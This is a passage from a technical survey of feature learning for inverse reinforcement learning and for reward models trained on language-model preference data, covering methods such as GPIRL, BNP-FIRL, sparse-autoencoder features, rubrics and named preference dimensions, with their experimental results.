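Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which uses every feature on the list, did only slightly better than the random baseline. MMPBoost, an earlier method, also builds new features out of listed ones but has no step for discarding irrelevant ones. When Levine and colleagues started MMPBoost from a single feature they knew to be relevant, it matched the expert's average speed but sometimes sped in the right lane, which this expert avoided.

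A tree puts each state in exactly one leaf, so FIRL cannot add up separate preferences. Suppose a driver's reward is the sum of a preference among three lanes and a preference among three speeds. A linear reward needs at most six features for this, but a tree needs nine leaves, one for each combination of lane and speed. Adding a third preference among three options raises these numbers to nine features and 27 leaves.

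### A flexible reward without explicit features

FIRL also assumes that the expert never makes mistakes, so it has to find a reward that makes every slip look like a good decision. A year later, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced this assumption with a probabilistic one, under which better actions are more likely but not certain. Their method, GPIRL, also abandons the tree. It represents the reward as a Gaussian process, a prior over functions in which similar states tend to have similar rewards. The covariance between the rewards of two states is

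$$k(x, x') = v \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \lambda_j (x_j - x'_j)^2\right)$$

where $x$ and $x'$ list the two states' features, $v$ is the overall variance, and $\lambda_j$ is the relevance of feature $j$. Suppose speed has a relevance of 1 and lane has a relevance of 0. The rewards of two states whose speeds differ by 2 then have a correlation of $e^{-2}$, or 0.14. Two states that differ only in lane have a correlation of 1, so they must have the same reward.

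GPIRL searches for feature relevances, and for rewards at a set of reference states, that together make the expert's behaviour probable and the reward function simple. A penalty pushes most relevances towards zero. The Gaussian process then predicts the rewards of all other states, including states in environments the expert never visited.

This approach can represent a driver who slows down near police, because fast states near police and fast states elsewhere have different features and can have very different rewards. But the learned relevances show only that speed and police both matter, so a person has to inspect the rewards to find out how they combine.

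Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL on a 32-by-32 grid scattered with coloured objects, in which the reward depended on the distance to objects of two of the colours. With 16 or more example paths of eight steps each, plans based on the learned reward did as well as plans based on the true one. In the highway task, they also tested each learned reward on new stretches of road. GPIRL did only modestly better than earlier methods on the original road but much better on the new ones. Levine and colleagues conclude that the earlier methods had learned a reasonable reward for the original road but expressed it using the wrong features.

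They chose these tasks to be difficult for linear rewards, and they expect older methods to do about as well as GPIRL when the designer already has good features. GPIRL can also settle on a poor solution, so they restarted it several times from random points.

### Composite features with an IBP prior

Choi and Kim's 2013 method, BNP-FIRL, builds explicit conjunctions as FIRL does, but several of them can apply to the same state, and their weights add up. It uses an Indian buffet process (IBP) table $Z$ with $M$ rows, where $Z_{mk} = 1$ means that atomic feature $m$ is part of composite $k$.

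Two further sets of ones and zeros complete the description. The negation table $U$ has the same shape as $Z$. If $U_{mk} = 1$, atomic feature $m$ enters composite $k$ as it is, and if $U_{mk} = 0$ it enters negated. The vector $x$ has one switch for each atomic feature, and setting $x_m = 0$ removes that feature from every composite at once. Composite $k$ is then

$$\phi_k = \bigwedge_{m:\; x_m = 1,\; Z_{mk} = 1} \tilde\psi_m^{(k)}$$

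where $\bigwedge$ means "and", and $\tilde\psi_m^{(k)}$ is the atomic feature or its negation. Here is an invented example with three atomic features and two composites:

| Atomic feature | Switch | Composite A | Composite B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | On | Included | Included |
| Near police | On | – | Included |
| In the left lane | Off | Included, negated | – |

Composite A means "fast", because the switch for the left lane is off. Composite B means "fast and near police". With a weight of 1 on A and −3 on B, driving fast has a reward of 1 away from police and −2 near them. Turning on the last switch would change composite A to "fast and not in the left lane".

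Choi and Kim assume that the data arise as follows:

1. Draw a probability $\kappa$ (kappa) from a beta distribution with parameters $b_1$ and $b_2$, and turn on each switch with probability $\kappa$.
2. Draw $Z$ from the IBP with concentration parameter $\alpha$.
3. Draw each entry of $U$ by tossing a fair coin.
4. Draw a weight for each composite, and add up the weights of the composites that apply in each state to get its reward.
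5. Draw the person's actions from Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood, which favours actions with a high long-run value.

The parameter $\alpha$ controls the number of composites, while $b_1$ and $b_2$ control how many atomic features the model uses at all. For example, if $b_1 = 1$, $b_2 = 9$, and five of the other 30 switches are on, the prior probability that the remaining switch is on is about 0.15.

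### How the sampler builds a composite

In each round, the sampler updates the switches, the negations, the table and the weights in turn. It redraws each switch by combining the prior with the likelihood of the behaviour when the switch is on and when it is off. For a negation, it compares only the likelihoods, because the prior gives both settings equal probability.

It then redraws whether each atomic feature belongs to each existing composite. If $\zeta$ of the other atomic features belong to a composite, the prior odds that this one does too are $\zeta$ to $M - \zeta$, where $M$ is the number of atomic features. With 31 atomic features, the prior odds that "fast" joins a composite consisting only of "near police" are 1 to 30. The driver's behaviour therefore has to be 30 times as probable under the conjunction as under "near police" alone before the two composites are equally plausible.

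For each atomic feature, the sampler also proposes a Poisson($\alpha/M$) number of new composites that contain only that feature, with negations and weights drawn from the prior. It accepts or rejects them by the Metropolis-Hastings rule, using only the likelihoods. A conjunction therefore starts as a single atomic feature or its negation and grows one part at a time. Finally, the sampler proposes a small change to each weight.

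With 31 atomic features and eight composites, there are up to 566 changes to consider in each round. Each change that alters the reward requires solving another planning problem.

Choi and Kim average the reward over all samples. They cannot average the composites, because the number of composites differs between samples, so they report those of the most probable sample.

### A learned reward next to the true one

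Choi and Kim tested BNP-FIRL on the same kind of coloured grid as Levine and colleagues. In cells within 3 of the first colour, the true reward was 1 if the cell was also within 2 of the second colour and −2 if it was not. The reward was 0 in all other cells. Each atomic feature indicated whether an object of some colour was within some distance, so four colours on a 32-by-32 grid gave 128 features.

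BNP-FIRL outperformed FIRL. It did about as well as GPIRL when the expert acted optimally and better when the expert sometimes acted at random. In the example they print, BNP-FIRL used four features and FIRL used 21:

| Weight | Composite feature |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | Within 3 of colour 1 and within 2 of colour 2 |
| −11.53 | Within 3 of colour 1 and not within 2 of colour 2 |
| −7.29 | Within 3 of colour 1, not within 2 of colour 2, and within 9 of colour 3 |
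| 0.51 | Not within 9 of colour 3 |

The true reward depends on only the first two features. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the best plan, so the learned weights can be divided by 8.61 and then compared with the true reward.

| Cell | True reward | Learned, colour 3 within 9 | Learned, colour 3 farther away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near colours 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.06 |
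| Near colour 1 only | −2 | −2.19 | −1.28 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

The learned reward is close to the true one within a distance of 9 from an object of the third colour. A single such object can cover about a quarter of the grid, so a few cover most of it. Elsewhere, the learned penalty is much too small, even though the third colour has no effect on the true reward.

Underestimating a penalty can change what an agent does. Suppose a shortcut crosses two penalised cells and reaches the rewarding area three steps sooner. Ignoring discounting, it loses 4 and gains 3 under the true reward, so it is not worth taking. Under the learned reward, the loss is only about 2.7 far from the third colour, so an agent would take the shortcut. An expert who stays out of the penalised cells gives little evidence of how bad they are.

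In the highway experiment, Choi and Kim's expert was the driver who slows down near police, and the methods learned from 200 steps of driving. BNP-FIRL again did better than FIRL but slightly worse than GPIRL. The rewards learned by BNP-FIRL and GPIRL looked very similar to the true one, while FIRL's looked very different.

### San Francisco taxis

Choi and Kim also used real data from 500 trips by 10 San Francisco taxis. They modelled the city as 20,531 road segments and assumed that each driver was trying to reach a known destination. The 18 atomic features described the road type, speed limit, number of lanes, whether the road was one-way, and the turn angle. They required all weights to be negative, so a segment could only lower a route's reward or leave it unchanged, and they used the same weights for every destination.

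They used five-fold cross-validation, fitting each method to 400 trips and predicting the other 100, and repeated this until they had predicted every trip. The first column of results is the share of correct decisions at intersections, and the second is the share of the distance on the correct roads.

| Method | Turns | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.06% | 32.91% |
| Weights set from feature counts | 83.79% | 43.42% |
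| Maximum entropy IRL, all atomic features | 80.27% | 42.80% |
| Bayesian IRL, all atomic features | 84.97% | 46.87% |
| BNP-FIRL, most probable sample | 86.22% | 48.42% |
| BNP-FIRL, average of samples | 86.28% | 48.70% |

BNP-FIRL predicted 1.3 percentage points more of the turns and 1.8 points more of the routes than Bayesian IRL, which uses a fixed feature basis. These gains are about 2.2 and 1.6 standard errors, based on the standard errors Choi and Kim report and assuming the two methods' errors are independent. The improvement on turns is fairly convincing, and the improvement on routes less so. Averaging over samples accounts for little of either gain, because the single most probable sample did nearly as well.

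The gains are small compared with the earlier improvement from Bayesian IRL with the fixed basis, which predicted 14 percentage points more of the routes than the shortest path did. Choi and Kim also did not test a larger fixed basis. The 18 atomic features and their negations form only 612 conjunctions of two different features, so a designer could have listed all of them and used a sparsity penalty.

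### What the taxi features mean

The most probable sample had nine features. Six were single atomic features or their negations, including "hard left turn" (weight −2.40) and "above 40 mph" (−1.38). The other three were conjunctions, one of which penalised any turn on a highway except a soft right, which Choi and Kim interpret as the turn onto an exit ramp.

They also conclude that drivers preferred primary streets (weight −0.11) to highways (−0.27). But another composite, "not a highway and not one-way", has a weight of −0.41. The next table adds up the weights for driving straight along a two-lane road with a speed limit of 30 to 40 mph.

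| Type of road | One-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Primary street | −0.11 | −0.52 |
| Secondary street | 0 | −0.41 |

The model ranks primary streets above highways only if they are one-way, and it ranks secondary streets above primary ones in both columns. Most of the penalty for a fast highway comes from the separate feature for a limit above 40 mph. Even readable features therefore need to be interpreted together, because each weight describes only what its feature adds to the others.

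Choi and Kim attribute the drivers' apparent dislike of highways to the short trips, which averaged 2.27 miles. If this explanation is right, the drivers may not dislike highways and would use them on a long ride to the airport. The model cannot learn that highway use depends on trip length, because trip length is not among the atomic features.

### How open the feature set is

Choi and Kim acknowledge that there are at most $3^M$ different composites, but justify the IBP by noting that the table can contain duplicate columns and any number of empty ones. For the taxis, the limit is $3^{18}$, or about 387 million. The number of distinct meanings is smaller, because many formulas are equivalent. For example, one learned composite includes "highway and not secondary street", which is equivalent to "highway" because a highway cannot also be a secondary street.

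The atomic features further limit how many distinct rewards BNP-FIRL can express. Two states with the same atomic features have the same composites and therefore the same reward, whatever the sampler does. If each road segment has one type, one speed limit and so on, there are at most $4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 6 = 576$ combinations of atomic features. A fixed basis with one feature for each combination could express every reward that BNP-FIRL can.

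BNP-FIRL's advantage is therefore that it needs less data. With 576 separate weights, observing hard left turns onto one kind of street would not help a designer estimate the weight for hard left turns onto another. The prior favours a few composites that each cover many combinations, so what the model learns from one combination also applies to others in the same composite.

Hahn and Zoubir (2017), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making*, call the approach feature selection rather than feature learning, because the reward features are already known. This is accurate for the atomic features but understates what the approach does with composites, since selecting "fast" and "near police" from a list does not capture a driver who slows down only near police. The designer still has to think of everything that could matter, as with any fixed basis.

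### Features without a reward

Hahn and Zoubir's model treats each observation, such as a scan of the road around a car, as a sum of hidden patterns plus noise, rather than starting from a designer's list of features. Each row of its IBP table is one entry of the observation, such as a cell in a map of the road, and each column is a pattern that covers some of those entries. A separate weight for each entry describes how strongly it appears in the pattern.

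Each pattern also has its own action probabilities, and the model averages them, weighted by how strongly each pattern is present. Suppose a scene is 0.8 "slow car ahead" and 0.2 "empty road". If the driver brakes with probability 0.9 for the first pattern and 0.05 for the second, the model predicts braking with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.73$.

This calculation does not involve a reward, so the sampler never has to solve a planning problem. But without a reward, the model describes only what the driver does in each kind of scene. A planner could use a reward to work out what the same driver would want after a road closes or a car becomes faster.

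Hahn and Zoubir tested the model on two short recordings from the KITTI driving dataset. In a traffic jam, it inferred 31 patterns and correctly predicted 74.32 per cent of the driver's actions. In a recording with a lane change, it inferred 17 patterns and predicted 73.33 per cent. Always predicting the most common action in the test frames would have been correct 46 and 48 per cent of the time, respectively. However, the model recognised only three of the 13 moments of acceleration in the second recording. The test frames were a random fifth of each recording. At ten frames per second, most had nearly identical neighbours in the training data, so predictions for a new drive would probably be worse.

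The patterns also mostly explain the scan rather than the decision. Each observation has thousands of entries but only one action, so a sampler can improve the fit much more by reconstructing the road than by predicting the driver's action. Hahn and Zoubir acknowledge that this can make the action almost irrelevant. They compensate by counting each action as many times as the observation has entries, which improves the predictions but departs from the original model.

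### An open number of reward functions

Some nonparametric methods leave the number of reward functions open instead of the number of features. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) uses a Dirichlet process to cluster recorded paths from several people. Each path belongs to one cluster, whose paths all share the same weights. The sampler reassigns one path at a time, combining the Dirichlet process prior with how well each cluster's weights explain the path. All clusters use the same fixed list of features. Hahn and Zoubir cite this paper for their remark about feature selection, but the remark must refer to Choi and Kim's 2013 method, because the 2012 method does not use an Indian buffet process (IBP).

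Choi and Kim tested the method on 12 recordings of the video game Mario Bros., three from each of four players with different styles. The eight features included collecting a coin and killing an enemy. The method grouped the recordings into five clusters. It put one of the coin collector's recordings with those of an all-round expert, and split the recordings of a player who liked killing enemies into two clusters. The weights mostly matched the players' styles. For example, the coin collector's cluster had a weight of 1 on coins and −0.81 on killing enemies.

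In 2012, Michini and How published a method that groups states rather than people. Hahn and Zoubir describe it as a search for a partition of the state space, using a Chinese restaurant process to leave the number of parts open. Such a method can show that someone pursues different goals in different places, but it produces clusters rather than overlapping features.

In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) tried to speed up the 2012 model. They used a 10-by-10 grid with 16 fixed features and 20 paths from two simulated experts, one who liked red objects and one who liked blue. After 500 rounds, the sampler had assigned every path to the right expert.

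The learned weights were much less accurate. After rescaling to length 1, they were on average 1.355 away from the true weights, while two unrelated sets of weights would be 1.41 apart. The paper nevertheless describes the weights on red and blue as accurately recovered. The grid happened to contain no blue objects, so the second expert's behaviour could show only a dislike of red, and no method could have learned the weight on blue from it.

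With a third expert, the assignments scored only 0.48 to 0.58 on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Katupilla and Lakshminath attribute this to overlap between the experts' paths. They write that the sampler found three clusters in every run, but also describe a run in which it could not maintain them.

Running the sampler on eight processors made it 4.8 times faster but reduced the score for two experts from 0.80 to 0.14. Each processor changed its copy of the weights slightly, and the program then treated the copies as different clusters. Katupilla and Lakshminath propose letting a single process update the weights to avoid this.

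### What has replaced these methods

A sampler that solves a planning problem for every small change is practical only for small environments with known rules. Much of the later work instead represents the reward as a neural network, which learns its own features during training. In adversarial methods, for example, one network learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner improves until the two are hard to distinguish. According to *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024), rewards learned this way are less transparent and hard to amend. The paper's method automatically selects a compact set of state features, and the resulting rewards are tested on control tasks with many continuous variables. This method is closer to FIRL than to the IBP because it looks for a short, readable list of features.

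Planning remains difficult even with flexible networks. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025) note that practical IRL algorithms often depend on repeated planning, delicate nested optimisation or adversarial training, which makes it harder to use modern learners. Their method uses ordinary classification and regression instead, so a researcher can use standard machine-learning tools for each step.

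Reward models for language models avoid the planning problem because annotators compare finished answers, but the features these models learn have no names.

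## Features found in preference data for language models

Most reward models for language models still fit paired choices with the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) formula and give each answer a single score, as *Open Rubric System* (2026) notes. The models differ in where their features come from and whether people can interpret those features.

### Embeddings as fixed bases

An embedding is a vector that a neural network computes from a text, and similar texts get similar vectors. If the network is frozen (not trained further), its embedding is a fixed feature basis, because the preference data determine only the weights on the features. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) describes reward modelling this way, with a given map from each prompt and answer to a list of features. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a frozen embedding with 4,096 entries.

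These features have no names, and a single entry in the embedding may not match anything a person would recognise. Suppose answers differ only in formality $f$ and warmth $h$, and a two-entry embedding stores $(f+h)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f-h)/\sqrt{2}$. A reader who gives formality a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 0 then has a weight of about 0.71 on each entry. The model predicts this reader's preferences exactly, but neither weight alone shows that the reader cares only about formality.

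A basis this long also needs far more data than a short one. Twenty choices provide at most 20 independent constraints on 4,096 weights, so a penalty or prior has to determine the rest. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Brown's small classes are a more likely reason than its earlier place in the alphabet, but a standard BTL model treats every difference between the schools as an equally plausible reason.

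A reward model trained end to end can adapt its features to people's choices and learn distinctions that a frozen embedding captures poorly. But its last layer still computes a weighted sum of many unnamed features, so the weights are no easier to interpret.

### Attribute scores and rubrics

A developer who wants readable features can name them in advance. An attribute-based reward model scores each answer on qualities such as helpfulness or verbosity, then combines the scores into one reward. *Open Rubric System* describes such designs, including ArmoRM and HelpSteer2, as among the strong practical baselines. This assessment of the field does not measure how much the named attributes contribute.

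*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) uses a shorter list of features, describing each flight by its departure time, duration, number of stops and price. An assistant recommends one of three flights, then observes which one the user preferred. The ideal assistant updates a probability distribution over the user's weights on these four features after each round, but the list of features never changes.

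A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge, usually a language model, applies to each answer. Each criterion, such as "suggests a concrete next step", is a feature. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), adding rubrics to the prompt of a 30-billion-parameter vision-language model raised its average score as a judge from 71.73 to 74.83. Filtering training data with rubrics raised a model's average on three benchmarks from 81.14 to 82.69, while filtering by outcome alone lowered it to 75.82.

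A bad rubric can mislead a judge, so *C2* (2026) trains on both helpful and misleading ones. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the method averages 78.5 per cent on preference benchmarks. A comparison model of the same size matched that score only with rubrics from a model four times larger.

According to *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), models without readable features still dominate two standard benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, although their scores are opaque and prone to surface bias. The paper's method learns a weight for each rubric in a bank and uses pairs of answers that are hard to tell apart to revise the bank during training. The list of features can therefore change, but a person can still read every entry.

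### From pairs of answers to named features

Movva and colleagues' method extracts features from the texts instead of starting with a list of them. It then names the features, and uses data on people's choices only after that.

For each pair of answers, the method computes an embedding of each answer and subtracts one from the other. As in a linear BTL model, whatever the two answers share cancels. A sparse autoencoder then approximates the difference $e_\Delta$ as a sum:

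$$e_\Delta \approx \sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is a dictionary vector that the autoencoder learned from the dataset, and $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in this pair. On average, only four of the 32 strengths are nonzero. A positive $z_j$ means answer A has more of the feature, and a negative one means answer B does. Many autoencoders allow only positive strengths. When Movva and colleagues tried this, zero could mean either that neither answer had the feature or that B had more of it, and the autoencoder learned redundant pairs of features, one for each direction.

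To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. It does this five times with different examples. A smaller model then judges which answer each description fits better in 300 other pairs. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these judgements and the feature's strength. The method keeps the description with the highest fidelity, but discards the feature if that description's correlation is not significant.

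Across seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 features survive. When principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most, replace the autoencoder's features, only 4.9 survive, so the autoencoder does make the features easier to describe. But its features have a mean fidelity of only 0.33, a correlation at which the description accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation in a feature's strength. Movva and colleagues treat the descriptions as a starting point and recommend looking at examples too.

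The choices enter in the last step, with a separate logistic regression for each named feature:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell_\Delta)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ is the function from the BTL formula and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count. Controlling for length matters because people prefer longer answers in many datasets, and any feature of long answers would otherwise look like a preference.

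The first two steps describe what a dataset could reveal about people, regardless of which answers they chose. For example, PRISM and Community Alignment both contain conversations about values. PRISM's answers come from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether they refuse. Community Alignment's answers come from a single model instructed to express diverse values, and they differ more in content.

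The autoencoder also selects features that reconstruct the text, as Hahn and Zoubir's patterns mostly reconstructed the road, so it can miss a small difference in wording that decides many choices. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, partly because an embedding is unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct.

### How much a few features predict

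The seven datasets are LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of Reddit comments, and the preference data for the Tulu 3 language model. LMArena contains votes from users who compare two models' answers, and the Reddit data use upvotes instead of annotators' judgments.

For five of them, Movva and colleagues compare the sparse features with the full embedding and with a reward model fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024. Each score is an AUC, the probability that a model rates a random pair that answer A won higher than a random pair that answer B won. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The last column is the sparse features' improvement over guessing divided by the reward model's.

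| Dataset | Sparse features | Full embedding | Fine-tuned reward model | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

On average, the sparse features recover 67 per cent of the reward model's improvement and 84 per cent of the full embedding's, with only about four active features per pair. These shares vary widely, and on HH-RLHF the features do not capture most of the predictive signal.

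The table also gives a rough idea of how much freezing an embedding reduces performance. The frozen embedding recovers 98 per cent of the reward model's improvement on LMArena but only 51 per cent on HH-RLHF. Part of the gap on HH-RLHF arises because this embedding covers only the answers, without the prompt. Adding interactions between prompt and answer raised its AUC there to 0.674. The reward model also starts from a different network, so freezing may not explain all of the remaining gap.

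The features are somewhat related to the reasons people give for their choices. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60.4 per cent of these explanations matched at least one of the four most active features, compared with 33.3 per cent for four random inactive features.

### Votes against refusals

The strongest preference in the LMArena data is against refusals. When one answer refuses and the other does not, the refusal has a predicted chance of winning of roughly 35 per cent and the other answer roughly 65 per cent, a gap of 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the strongest values of this feature and found answers that correctly refused toxic requests, often next to answers with unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

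HH-RLHF annotators have the opposite preference. In that dataset, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowers an answer's predicted chance of winning by 14 points. Developers commonly combine the two datasets, which trains the model on conflicting choices, and the overall accuracy does not show the conflict.

Movva and colleagues used each pair's strength on the refusal feature to find votes against refusals. They reversed up to 1,000 of these votes, starting with the pairs where the feature was strongest, and retrained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent. Guessing scores 25 per cent, so the original model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Accuracy on the other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

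The same correction changes LMArena's rankings. Of 30 models from 2024 and 2025, 16 moved by at least 50 points on the site's Elo scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. The method only located the votes, and the researchers had to judge for themselves that those votes were wrong, because the data could not show it.

### One feature, different weights

People also disagree about the same feature. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could let a feature's weight vary between annotators:

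$$\beta_{j,a} \sim N(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

where $\beta_j$ is the average weight of feature $j$, $\beta_{j,a}$ is its weight for annotator $a$, and $\tau_j$ is the standard deviation between annotators. The feature with the most disagreement is the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. Its average weight is −0.37, so most people prefer lists, but its standard deviation is 0.42. The model estimates that 18 per cent of annotators prefer paragraphs. The next most divisive feature has a standard deviation of only 0.22.

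Movva and colleagues then personalised this one weight, using the average as a prior. With 16 of an annotator's conversations, AUC on that annotator's remaining conversations rose by up to 1.1 per cent. With fewer conversations, choosing those in which the feature was strongest helped more than choosing at random. The gain is small, and they acknowledge that black-box personalisation may achieve more. But the named feature gives developers more control, since they can adapt the format of answers to each user without also adapting the answers' politics.

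### Sparse features inside a reward model

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, build a reward model from the features of sparse autoencoders that other researchers trained on the internal activations of language models. They compare how often each feature is active in preferred and in rejected answers, and keep the 128 features most associated with preferred answers and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. The reward model measures how strongly an answer's activations point in the direction of each of these 256 features, and a small network turns the measurements into a score.

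With Gemma 2 9B, a model from 2024, the choice of directions made only a modest difference to accuracy:

| Input to the reward model | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| All activations | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions come within 1.4 to 2.9 points of the selected ones, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the selected directions represent what people care about. When the reward model filtered new answers for training a language model, using the selected directions instead of the full activations produced models that scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the selected features changing less between the original data and the new answers. Their procedure doesn't name the features it selects, so interpreting the reward would require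 a further step, such as adding descriptions like those of Movva and colleagues.

### Features that a language model proposes

A language model can also propose named features directly. Inverse Constitutional AI shows a language model individual pairs, prompts it for principles that could explain the choices, and clusters the suggestions. Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own, which uses an autoencoder, by taking each method's ten leading features on five datasets. Of the autoencoder's 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI.

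The features proposed by the language model were more general, such as answering the question with specifics, and none captured the LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, eight of the language model's ten features remained significant in a regression that included both lists, compared with four of the autoencoder's. The two methods can therefore complement each other.

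Wojtowicz and colleagues, who wrote *From Weights to Words*, go further and use proposed features to learn one person's preferences. Their method builds a basis in five stages:

1. It samples 100 pairs of options, ranging from very similar to very different.
2. A language model gives five possible reasons for choosing each option, which makes 1,000 reasons in total.
3. The language model groups the reasons into themes and condenses the main ones into a small number of dimensions. Each has a name and a description of its two ends, such as "emotional depth", which runs from emotionally neutral films to highly emotional ones.
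4. The language model compares pairs of options on each dimension, and a separate BTL model for each dimension turns the comparisons into scores.
5. For each dimension, a regression finds the direction in the frozen embedding that best predicts the scores.

These stages use no human choices. The features are reasons that are plausible according to a language model, Qwen3-32B, so the features may inherit its biases, as Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers choose the number of dimensions by finding the point beyond which more dimensions capture little additional variance. They use 10 for moral dilemmas and films, and 15 for wines and language models' answers. The learner then estimates 10 or 15 weights from a person's choices instead of 4,096.

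### Two studies of named features

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two preregistered studies, one with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and one with 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices. The researchers measured accuracy by leaving out one choice at a time and predicting it from the others.

About a third of the participants only made choices. For them, the named basis was 8.1 points more accurate on dilemmas and 6.8 points more accurate on films than projecting the embedding onto ten random directions ($p < 0.0001$ in both cases). The random projection was a weak baseline because ten random directions out of 4,096 keep 0.24 per cent of the variance on average, while the named directions kept about 15 per cent.

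Ten principal components are a harder test because no other ten directions keep more variance. The named basis kept 58 per cent as much variance as the principal components for dilemmas and 47 per cent as much for films. It still predicted choices better than this simpler method on dilemmas and about equally well on films. The preregistered tests do not include a model that uses all 4,096 entries with a penalty on the weights, which would be closer to ordinary practice.

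The other participants could also correct the model. After each choice, they saw what it inferred about three dimensions. Someone who picked *The Color Purple* over *Meet the Spartans*, for instance, might see the inference that they love emotional depth. One group could affirm or remove each inference, and another could change it to any of five levels, from "prefer to skip" to "love". The responses give a rough estimate $\bar\theta$ of the person's weights, and the final weights $\theta$ minimise

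$$-\sum_t \log P(\text{choice}_t \mid \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta - \bar\theta\|^2$$

The first term measures how badly the weights fit the choices, and the second penalises large weights. The third pulls the weights towards what the person said, with strength $\mu$.

At the end, participants compared two summaries of their preferences, one from a model that used their corrections and one from a model that did not. In the last column, a positive number means participants preferred the summary from the model that used their corrections.

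| Study | Correction | Change in accuracy (points) | Preference between summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | Affirm or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas | Five levels | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films | Affirm or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Films | Five levels | +2.6 | +1.37 |

Accuracy did not rise when people affirmed or removed inferences about films. One possible explanation is that removing a wrong inference only marks it as wrong, while a five-level scale lets people reverse it. But on dilemmas, affirming and removing led to a larger gain than the scale did. For films, people still clearly preferred the corrected summary ($p < 0.0001$) and rated the corrected model's predictions as more accurate.

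The mismatch is wider than the table shows, because the accuracy figures use settings tuned by cross-validation after the study, while participants judged summaries produced with the original settings. With those settings, corrections improved accuracy on films by 0.1 points for one group and 0.5 for the other, and neither gain was significant. Both groups still preferred the corrected summaries, so people can endorse a new description of their preferences even if it predicts their choices no better than the original.

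Neither study used language models' answers. For those answers, the 15 named dimensions captured only 6.2 per cent of the variance, about 14 per cent as much as 15 principal components. The dimensions also overlapped more than in the other domains. For example, they included both "actionability" and "practicality". Much of the variance between answers may be unrelated to preferences, so these figures do not mean that the dimensions would predict preferences badly. But Wojtowicz and colleagues evaluated them only offline, without collecting new choices from people.

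### Compared with the Indian buffet process

The older models with an Indian buffet process (IBP) prior and the newer methods leave different things to the data.

| Approach | Who or what supplies the raw material | Who sets the number of features | Uncertainty about the features | Can people read the features? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Görür and colleagues | Choice counts alone | The data, under an IBP prior | Kept, as many sampled tables | Only by guessing from the options that share them |
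| Choi and Kim | A designer's atomic features | The data, under an IBP prior | Kept, as many sampled tables | Yes, as logical combinations |
| Rubrics | People or a language model | Whoever writes or revises the list | Not kept | Yes |
| Movva and colleagues | An embedding of the answers | The researchers (32, about 4 active) | Not kept | Partly, through descriptions |
| SparseRM | A language model's activations and an existing autoencoder | The researchers (128 on each side) | Not kept | Not without a further naming step |
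| Wojtowicz and colleagues | A language model's reasons and a frozen embedding | The researchers (10 or 15) | Not kept | Yes |

Movva and colleagues call dictionary size a judgement call. They tried sizes from 16 to 128 and found that sizes above 32 did not improve predictions. On Community Alignment, however, a dictionary of 32 features included 24 distinct ones with reliable descriptions, while a dictionary of 128 included 72. The number of differences found in the annotators' answers therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

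An IBP with a concentration parameter of 4 would also give each pair four features on average. For 10,000 pairs, it would give about 39 features in total on average, close to the 32 the researchers chose, though the number inferred from the data could be higher or lower. Movva and colleagues report uncertainty about how much each feature matters to voters but not about which features there are, although two training runs on HH-RLHF produced largely similar lists.

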